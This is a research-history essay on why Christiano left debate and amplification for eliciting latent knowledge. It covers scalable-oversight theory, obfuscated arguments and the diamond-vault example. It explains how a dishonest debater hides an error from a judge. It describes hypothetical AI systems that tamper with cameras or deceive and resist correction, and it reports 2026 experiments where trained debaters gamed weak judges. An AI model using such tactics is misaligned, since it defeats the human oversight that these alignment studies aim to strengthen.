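# Why Paul Christiano moved from AI safety via debate to eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments

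## What debate and amplification promised, and when Christiano began to doubt them

Paul Christiano is a theoretical computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. He helped invent two methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person with AI assistants splits a hard question into easier ones, and a new model learns from the combined answers. Between 2020 and 2022, Christiano's theoretical work moved to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. He then turned to a formal theory of heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it.

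Christiano received a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team responsible for aligning language models (Filan, 2021). He left at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that at first consisted only of him. He moved on from debate without ever declaring it refuted. His reasons depend on what he had hoped debate and amplification would do, and on the unusually strict standard by which he judged them.

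### How a debate works

People usually train an AI system either by showing it what to do or by rating what it does. Neither works when the task is too hard for a person to do or to rate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person's judgement of the designs may be far from the best possible, and observing how a real transit system performs takes about ten years per data point. Developers can instead use something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but an AI system that optimizes hard for it may learn to manipulate the users.

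In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using a second AI system to check the first. Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and the judge then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and both debaters are trained to win it. After training, the user can take the opening answer without holding a debate, because the model should have learned to open with an answer that survives attack.

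Debaters must stick to one line of argument. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical question in any given setting.

### Why complexity theory gave grounds for hope

The case for debate came from an analogy with computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a simple program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually treat such computations as feasible. On its own, H can answer only easy questions (the class P). If an AI system can give H a proposed solution x to check, H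 can settle any question whose solutions are easy to verify, even if they are hard to find (the class NP). If a second system can then reply with an objection y, the first system wins when there is some x that H accepts whatever the objection, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. This includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a deterministic physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as its state at any moment is small enough to write down.

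One of the paper's examples shows how debate can settle a question too large for the judge to check directly. The question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is false and the two halves add up to it, at least one half-count must also be false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about a hundred rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

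The full justification for Alice's total is an enormous tree of arguments, in which a claim breaks into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until each is small enough to check. The judge sees one path through the tree. If both players play perfectly, one path is enough, because Bob would have steered the debate towards a flaw if there were one.

But Bob has to know which half-count is wrong. The theorem guarantees that he does by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only". A real debater might know that a total is wrong but not which half contains the error, which makes possible what researchers later called obfuscated arguments. Irving and colleagues also worried that human judges might believe what they want to believe, and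 that a sophisticated argument might depend on concepts that no judge can follow.

### Amplification, and why the two methods share a fate

With amplification, a person would split the vacation question among several copies of the current model, asking one which places fit the budget, another which are pleasant in February, and another how long it takes to get a passport. The person then combines the answers into a recommendation. The model trains on the original question paired with that recommendation, so that a single copy learns to give directly the answer that had taken a person and several copies. The cycle then repeats with copies of the improved model.

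At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and the model learns to copy simple answers. The person can then use the model's simple answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. Because human time is limited, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this second model generates the training data. If all goes well, the final system approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the original person. The hope is that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues thought even a 10% improvement would give a useful training signal.

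Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and they described the two as approximately equivalent. The complexity class PSPACE can be defined using either polynomial-length games between opponents, which correspond to debate, or polynomial-depth recursion, which corresponds to amplification. The two methods differ in practice. If the judge can compare any two destinations, debate finds the best vacation in two turns, whereas amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand destinations. Still, both depend on breaking a hard question down until a person can deal with the pieces, so knowledge that is hard to break down is a problem for both. Christiano's later objections mostly treat the two methods as one family.

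The experimental support in 2018 was limited. For debate, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them. The experiment involved no human judge and no language. For amplification, Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-coded program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues noted that these experiments did not test whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

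### The two demands

Christiano later held both methods to a worst-case standard, which he set out in *My research methodology* (March 2021). The outcome he most wants to avoid is an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He calls such a system "egregiously misaligned". His research alternates between thinking of a training method and thinking of a plausible story in which the method produces such a system. He rejects the method if he finds one such story, even an unlikely one.

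His first example is ordinary human feedback. An AI system predicts what a set of cameras will show if it follows a given plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for the plan with the best rating. If the system understands the world better than the raters do, some plan may quietly gain control of the cameras and make them show a pleasant fiction. That fiction can look better than any real future, so the search selects the plan that produces it. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, but for his purposes it only had to be plausible.

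The second demand is that a method be competitive, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than the unsafe system someone would otherwise build. A cautious developer could avoid many failure stories by refusing to rely on anything people cannot understand, but the resulting system would lose out to a less cautious rival's. Amplification and debate had trouble meeting both demands when a model used inaccessible information, which is facts that people can neither check nor reach by reasoning.

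Christiano wanted a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story, partly because setting the bar that high makes research faster. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than working out how it will behave in practice, and a method that is supposed to work in every case can be tested on simple, extreme ones. Researchers also don't have to predict what future AI systems will look like. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding such a method, which he thought was high enough to bet on. A few weeks later, in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread, he put the odds of finding a method that looks right on paper at about 50-50. He said this was probably his biggest disagreement with the people around him, whose view he summed up as "sure doesn't sound like that's going to happen".

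The weak point is the word "plausible". Christiano conceded that his statement of the problem was "incredibly imprecise", and that his stories involve learned models much simpler than any real neural network. He argued that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on more complex reasoning. That seems a reasonable way to choose research problems, but it means that when Christiano rejects a method, he is not predicting that it will fail in practice. Christiano says that Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the debate paper, was never as worried about these problems as he was, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice.

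### When the doubts began

The best source for the dates is Christiano's reply to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, under the methodology post. Shah observed that people had been raising much the same objection to amplification for years. They had asked how people who know only one of two languages could supervise a translator by splitting up the work. Shah asked what had changed to make Christiano start on a different algorithm.

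Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail. He may have been most optimistic midway through writing a post about an early version, but by the time he finished the post he had thought of a way that version might fail too. He remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop, he thought in 2016. At the time he thought the learning might happen inside the tree of subquestions. Around then he also began to think that amplification could at best supply good starting beliefs, which would then have to be updated on evidence. Until mid-2017 he still found it plausible that something like amplification would work "without too many big changes", but by early 2018 he thought it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients".

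Christiano's doubts are older than the publications suggest. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", the amplification paper, appeared in October 2018, months after he had privately reached this view, and it still said that the method would probably carry over to complex real-world tasks.

He gave two reasons why his views had moved slowly. In 2016 he had switched to more applied work, which left less time for theory. He had also been unsure what a method would need to do to be safe in the worst case, and it took him many worked examples to find out. The posts of 2020 and 2021 were "largely about catching up in public communications". Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked about a June 2020 post in which Christiano had denied becoming more pessimistic about amplification. Christiano answered that its hard cases were basically those he had described a year and a half earlier.

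This account is Christiano's recollection, three years later, of what he used to think, but the earlier post supports it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, which by that reckoning dates from about the start of 2019, he asked whether debate and amplification can match every kind of reasoning that works, or whether some of it is beyond any team of humans. He thought that even if the idealized versions could match it all, none of the practical versions he listed would plausibly do so "without some additional mechanisms", which is close to the "extra ingredients" of his later account.

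Christiano sounded more hopeful in public that year. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, presented an interview with him as part of a project on optimism about AI, and the summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes him as "relatively optimistic" about amplification. I see no contradiction, because a researcher can think that a method lacks important parts and still expect to find them.

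### Leaving OpenAI

In the reply to Shah, Christiano wrote that he had stopped doing theory for a while because he wanted to help get applied work going, and that he was returning to it "for a variety of reasons". He said his story was "definitely not" that he now believed his algorithms weren't ready. The dates fit his account, since he stayed at OpenAI for about three years after deciding that amplification needed new ingredients. He also mentioned that plenty of people he knew thought it had been unreasonable to leave theory when he did and would be unreasonable to go back now.

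In the question-and-answer thread, Christiano said he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to return to conceptual and theoretical work, as he had always expected to, and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. He would probably have gone sooner, but Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team. Many of the colleagues he talked with were also leaving, which made staying less attractive. He remained enthusiastic about OpenAI's applied alignment work and still recommended it to others. Asked which work he was most proud of, he named as candidates making human feedback practical as a training method and the line of theory that led to amplification and then to "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification".

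## The obfuscated arguments problem: false arguments whose error cannot be found

At OpenAI, Christiano also helped test debate on people. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they had fixed a series of problems with the rules but then found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which neither side could find the mistake, though both knew there was one. They called this an obfuscated argument.

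### The experiments

People played both the debaters and the judge, and the questions were physics problems about things like an iceberg, a ball on a string or a train on a circular track. The judge stood in for someone supervising an AI system that knows more than they do, so Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who could reason well but couldn't solve the problems alone. Their first judges, hired through the online platform Positly, did poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

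Dishonest debaters exploited the early rules in several ways. They dodged questions and steered away from the weak parts of their case, so Barnes and Christiano made each side state explicit claims and continued the debate on one disputed claim at a time. Debaters could also say something ambiguous early on and later pick whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement, so that the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

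Debates also needed a rule for judging stated probabilities. If something is 98% likely and a dishonest debater claims 99.99%, a judge who simply picks the better answer will side with that debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the probabilities for accuracy.

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence is a handful of example argument trees, and they give no figure for how often the tactic worked on judges. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, they replied "Not systematically". The examples are good evidence that people can build such arguments out of ordinary physics, but they are little evidence of how often a trained AI system would do so.

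### One error among 1,024 claims

A construction in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that she thinks is as likely to be true as false, and argues for F with two subclaims, that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. In formal logic, an "if-then" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Because F is false, exactly one subclaim is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Neither Alice nor Bob knows whether A is true, so neither knows which subclaim is false.

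Bob asks her to defend A. She picks another coin-flip statement, B, and makes two claims, "if B, then A" and "if it is true that B implies A, then A". When A is true, both claims are true. When A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. (Alice can't instead claim "B" and "if B, then A", because if A were true and B false, she would add an error to a sound part of her argument.) She defends "if A, then F" in the same way. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false, so there is always exactly one error, however many times she splits.

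After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 final claims, one of them false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it, and needs 512 checks for an even chance. If Bob instead follows a single path down the tree, he has to guess at every split, so he reaches the error in one debate out of 1,024. Twenty rounds of splitting would give more than a million final claims.

A judge would be suspicious if an argument about icebergs depended on a string of irrelevant coin flips. So in practice, the dishonest debater looks for a relevant subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if her answer is right but only about 50% likely if it is wrong. After she has done this many times, either her answer is true, or she has collected enough useful false assumptions to argue for it easily.

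### Why the judge can't just reject such arguments

An honest argument can look the same to the judge, who sees a complicated argument that one debater says is very probably sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks is correct in an honest argument, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano also drew up two honest argument trees for comparison. Each already contained about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side. They thought this requirement was probably too demanding.

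Honest debaters often can't give their real reasons for an answer, so a judge can't spot an obfuscated argument just by noticing that nobody would really have reached the answer that way. A physicist may know the answer because she has solved many similar problems and one approach feels right. To persuade a layperson, she has to build a long argument from simpler principles, and it may be just as fragile as the dishonest one.

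Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite although nobody knows its factors. The honest debater applies a test for primes and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong, without saying which.

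They did not think this particular case would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor would be very weak evidence that none exists. They saw no such obvious difference in the physics examples.

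They wrote that Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out the general problem years earlier, which is that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. Their new observation was that people arguing in ordinary language can often create such situations, and in a way that seems hard to tell apart from honest play.

Amplification has a similar problem, which came up in the discussion under the post. Suppose a person wants to know whether a large number is prime and asks each copy of the model whether the number has a factor in a particular range. The copies can't tell, so each answers "probably not", which is right for nearly every range. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. This can happen without an opponent planning it, if the question is split into parts that the model can't answer. The person can't always distinguish a bad split from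 a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

### How much the theory lost

In the 2018 analogy, debate could answer any question in PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be far too long for anyone to read. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have that, but they had hoped that a model's learned concepts could let debaters navigate a huge argument tree without visiting most of it.

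They now thought this hope had been "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA. A question belongs to MA if a true "yes" always has a proof of polynomial length that a fast checker, which may flip coins, will probably accept, while the checker will probably reject any supposed proof of a false "yes". The debater must therefore be able to write down the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that with arguments that short, developers might not need an elaborate debate. Both sides could write out their full case, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws.

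The one exception was a large argument that was robust, meaning that its conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. A judge could still trust such an argument, because if its conclusion were wrong, a few random checks would probably find an error. Most of the theoretical progress since 2020 has come from making this exception precise.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step of her reasoning. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks it. Bob doesn't have to guess, because every step is small enough to check. For example, if the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice lists the studies she found, each decision to include or exclude one, and the statistics. Bob might object that one study has an obvious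 flaw, and the judge rules on that study alone.

They proved that the honest debater can win in polynomial time even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. This improves on the 2018 theorem, which needed an all-powerful honest debater. But it applies to roughly the cases where Barnes and Christiano thought debate was still safe, since someone must be able to write the full argument in steps that people can judge.

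That argument may be too long to be practical. A 2024 follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers a model that answers quickly using shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument people could check might be about as long as the training data. Letting Alice leave parts of her reasoning unexpanded until Bob challenges them makes the debate much shorter, but also makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

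The judge's time is a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any problem debate can efficiently settle in principle, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the debate, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. But the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help with errors that the debaters can't find.

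### Making Alice find the error

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that in earlier versions of debate, an obfuscated argument lets a dishonest debater force a draw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the game so that the dishonest debater loses. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice is rewarded only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

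Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims and one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice gains almost nothing, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

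But Bob can give the same answer when Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true. He would then call a true conclusion false while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. The proof needs a stability condition to rule this out. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, so a small ρ means the argument is robust.

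If a drug's effectiveness depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them found that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. This gives a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all of its n subclaims to be true, ρ is n, because changing one subclaim chosen at random always overturns the conclusion, while each subclaim has only a 1/n probability of being changed. Long chains of reasoning in which every step matters are therefore very unstable.

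Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum expected reward if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim it uses. They also proved that for any dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low without using much more computing power than she does, even if her argument is unstable. So if the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it doesn't start rewarding false ones.

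The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. It shows that a suitable strategy exists, but training would have to find it. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake.

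### Does this answer the 2020 problem?

When the protocol came out in June 2025, Barnes wrote in the online discussion that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Another commenter suggested that people might not have realized that the problem threatens only the ability to accept true answers, since a protocol can always guard against false ones. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the problem in the 2020 post was how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the post's examples.

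Barnes seems right about this. Stability excludes the long, fragile honest arguments that worried her and Christiano. The protocol's designers acknowledged that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They had shown that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the answer. That condition may hold in much of empirical science, but probably not for a long mathematical proof. They suggested requiring the debaters to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

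Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, or someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where any error would be. Mathematicians understand the honest proof in the RSA example this well, because they have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is true.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) clarifies this limit with a protocol in which Bob first checks whether Alice's argument is too fragile. If it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random to check, giving more weight to those that matter more. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her when no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts on her side must be misreported, so one random check catches her at least a quarter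 of the time. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error could overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that the argument is too fragile.

This protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees hold for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. If the debate is d levels deep, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs roughly ρ^d debates to be likely to catch it.

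Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can question but not look inside. In the ten-level tree above, both halves of every split must be true, so ρ is 2 and ρ^d is 1,024. Up to a constant factor, the judge and an honest Bob can do no better than checking the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano had said only that they saw no way around the problem, and this result proves that there is none within this model.

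The difference doesn't seem to come from having a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses only one AI system and a verifier. Li and colleagues say that one of its two main results relies on a robustness condition that is a special case of the same sensitivity bound, and that the other relies on human judgements having a convenient algebraic structure.

### Training debaters in 2026

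Recent experiments have tested whether debate training works, which is an easier question than whether it still works when arguments are obfuscated. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When Alice's solutions went straight to the judge, she learned to fool it, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. When Bob criticized each solution first, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and then held up. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

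The result depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a plain-language summary by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports "a lot of silly, surface level attempts" to sway the judge even with the limit, including capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a word limit may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle but genuine error.

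In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues saw accuracy rise while the judge got worse. Their critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed with a solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. Accuracy still improved, apparently because a good solution remained the best way to win the few debates that could be won.

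These failures come from a judge that is easy to impress. The debates were a few turns long and the solutions were short enough for a critic to read in full, so nobody had to search a large argument tree for a hidden mistake. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found that the judge's ability matters. Across code, logic and maths, debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed, only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

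The most direct test of the newer theory had discouraging results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

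## Why Christiano turned to eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano ranked obfuscated arguments below another problem, which concerns how AI systems acquire knowledge. He described that problem publicly in June 2020, six months before the debate results came out.

### Knowledge that no debater can lay out

A model that predicts what a person will say next may form a detailed picture of what that person is thinking. People can check the predicted words but not the picture of the thoughts. Christiano called facts like the person's thoughts inaccessible information. He counted a fact as accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model trained on facts they can check would also report it correctly. For example, a model trained to forecast tomorrow might also forecast next month. Whether someone has hacked a computer may be inaccessible, even though what its screen shows is accessible.

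Christiano thought that people who ignored inaccessible facts would lose out. He imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on some easily measured number. Its code would become unmaintainable, it would lose its customers' goodwill and it would get into trouble with regulators, because the tests wouldn't measure any of these problems. An AI system that used inaccessible facts to pursue some goal of its own could outcompete people who relied only on what they could check.

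Debate was supposed to help people reach facts they can't check directly. Suppose a model was trained on an enormous number of videos and learned a theory of how the world works because it fits them well. To defend the theory as she defended her count of primes, Alice would have to state how well it fits each half of the videos, then split whichever half Bob disputes. A trained model doesn't know the figure for every half, quarter and eighth that Bob might dispute. There are too many to memorize, and it can't recompute them on request because that would mean redoing much of its training.

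In *My research methodology*, Christiano turned this into a failure story. The model learns to predict events off screen, such as what code a computer is running, and these predictions are valuable and have no close substitute. A developer who refuses to use them falls behind, but one who uses them may choose a plan in which those computers hack the cameras, and no assistant or debater can reveal the hack.

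Training the model to answer questions about such facts doesn't obviously help. Nobody can check the answers, so a trainer can only reward those that sound plausible and are consistent with each other. A model could earn that reward by reporting what it believes, or by predicting which answer would most please the trainer. Christiano worried that the second strategy might be simpler to learn, and eighteen months later the same worry was central to ELK.

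### Imitative generalization

In July 2020 Christiano proposed a remedy, which he first called "learning the prior" and later imitative generalization. It left him more optimistic about debate and amplification than he had been a month earlier. Training normally searches for a neural network that predicts the data, whether or not anyone can understand the network. Imitative generalization instead searches for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict the data well.

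Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), illustrated the idea with dog breeds. The labelled photographs happen to show every husky on snow, but some of the unlabelled ones show huskies on grass. An ordinary network may learn that a photo with many white pixels in the bottom half shows a husky, and then get the huskies on grass wrong. Imitative generalization instead searches for written instructions, Z. People judge how plausible the instructions are in themselves, and how likely each label y is for a photo x if the instructions are true. The search looks for the Z that maximizes

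log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the labelled photos. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fits the photos as well as the rule about white pixels does, but people find it much more plausible, so it wins. They then use the instructions to label the new photos. Models trained to imitate these human judgements do most of the work, and no person ever has to consider more than one photo at a time.

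If this worked for everything an AI system learns, people could use the system's knowledge to notice a hacked camera. But the instructions, Z, might be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that people could consult them through debate or amplification, with each debater quoting the relevant passages, so the approach still depended on one of those methods working. He later gave up the idea that Z could be much larger than a neural network, apparently in part because of obfuscated arguments.

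Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words efficiently. Barnes considered letting Z be a neural network with notes explaining its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears", but the notes could be wrong. A note calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photos perfectly, and only people's sense of what is plausible could rule it out.

By March 2021 Christiano had found a case in which the obvious versions of the method failed. Suppose the best model of the world describes only atoms, and the camera's data can easily be read off a simulation of them. A description that helps people predict the video must then include all the facts about atoms. Adding an explanation of which atoms make up a person would make the description longer and less probable without improving its predictions. The search would therefore leave it out, and people would have a model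 that predicted the video very well but could not be used to find out whether anyone was alive.

Christiano noticed that this story contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate a world that contains the computer in atomic detail. But the same problem arose when he replaced the atoms with concepts that were simpler but still alien to people. He concluded that something like this could probably happen.

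### How Christiano ranked his reasons

Christiano ranked the problems most clearly in his March 2021 reply to Rohin Shah. "The big issue", he wrote, was that the intermediate results of learning are too large to memorize and too much work to reproduce. "On top of that", debate and amplification probably couldn't handle very large argument trees even if a model could memorize them, for the reasons Barnes had reported. He thought this second problem should have been obvious in advance, but too many things were possibly broken for each to get the attention it deserved. He also admitted that nobody had yet written up a very clean argument that learning inside the tree must fail.

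In November 2021, when someone asked whether people were still pursuing iterated amplification, Christiano named the same two problems. He wrote that argument trees could still be arbitrarily large compared with what a human overseer could handle, but that their size now seemed limited by what the models could do. He said both problems had motivated imitative generalization, which he saw as "pretty contiguous" with amplification and based on very similar assumptions. He considered both approaches training strategies rather than paradigms, and he was now looking at the cases that were hardest for all such strategies.

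The dates and the design of imitative generalization both support treating the learning problem as Christiano's main reason for the change. He introduced the method as an answer to inaccessible information months before he and Barnes published their results on obfuscated arguments, although he may already have known about those results. The method also requires debaters to search a library, which he would have been unlikely to propose if his main worry had been that they can't search huge argument trees.

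Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Christiano had also considered the more ominous possibility that it might produce a capable system that plans in pursuit of its own goals. He had hoped that imitative generalization could extract what such a system knows without building the system itself. But if the system's model of the world contained none of the concepts people use, people given that model might still be unable to tell whether the system's plans were dangerous. This led him to see the mismatch between human concepts and the model's as a central problem.

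### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the new problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The diamond is in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. As in Christiano's earlier example of human feedback, the system searches for the actions whose predicted video people would rate best. A model called the predictor makes these predictions. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent that this will happen.

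The owner could therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only in cases they understand, for example when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The owner hopes a reporter trained on these cases will also answer honestly in harder ones.

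Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with links showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is. A direct translator uses the predictor's variables to find the diamond and reports its location. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and infers what a person would conclude from them.

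If a thief leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. But the training data contain no such case, because people could tell what was happening in every example they labelled. If they sometimes mislabelled examples, the human simulator would even score better than the direct translator, because it would copy their mistakes.

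Real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues didn't expect messiness to make honest reporting any easier.

### What still goes wrong if debate works

An obvious improvement is to collect harder examples by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then report what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of only a few others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong in training, but one that checks all hundred flaws gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

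Debate and amplification are meant to help people learn such facts with assistance from AI systems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that there might be no safe way to train such assistants, but for the sake of argument they assumed "the best", meaning that the assistants do science as well as they can and honestly describe what they find. They explained that ARC chose its focus because Christiano had explored obstacles to debate and amplification and considered the worst difficulties "to be ones that come up even in this optimistic case". A footnote to that sentence names nine examples of writing on the subject, including obfuscated arguments.

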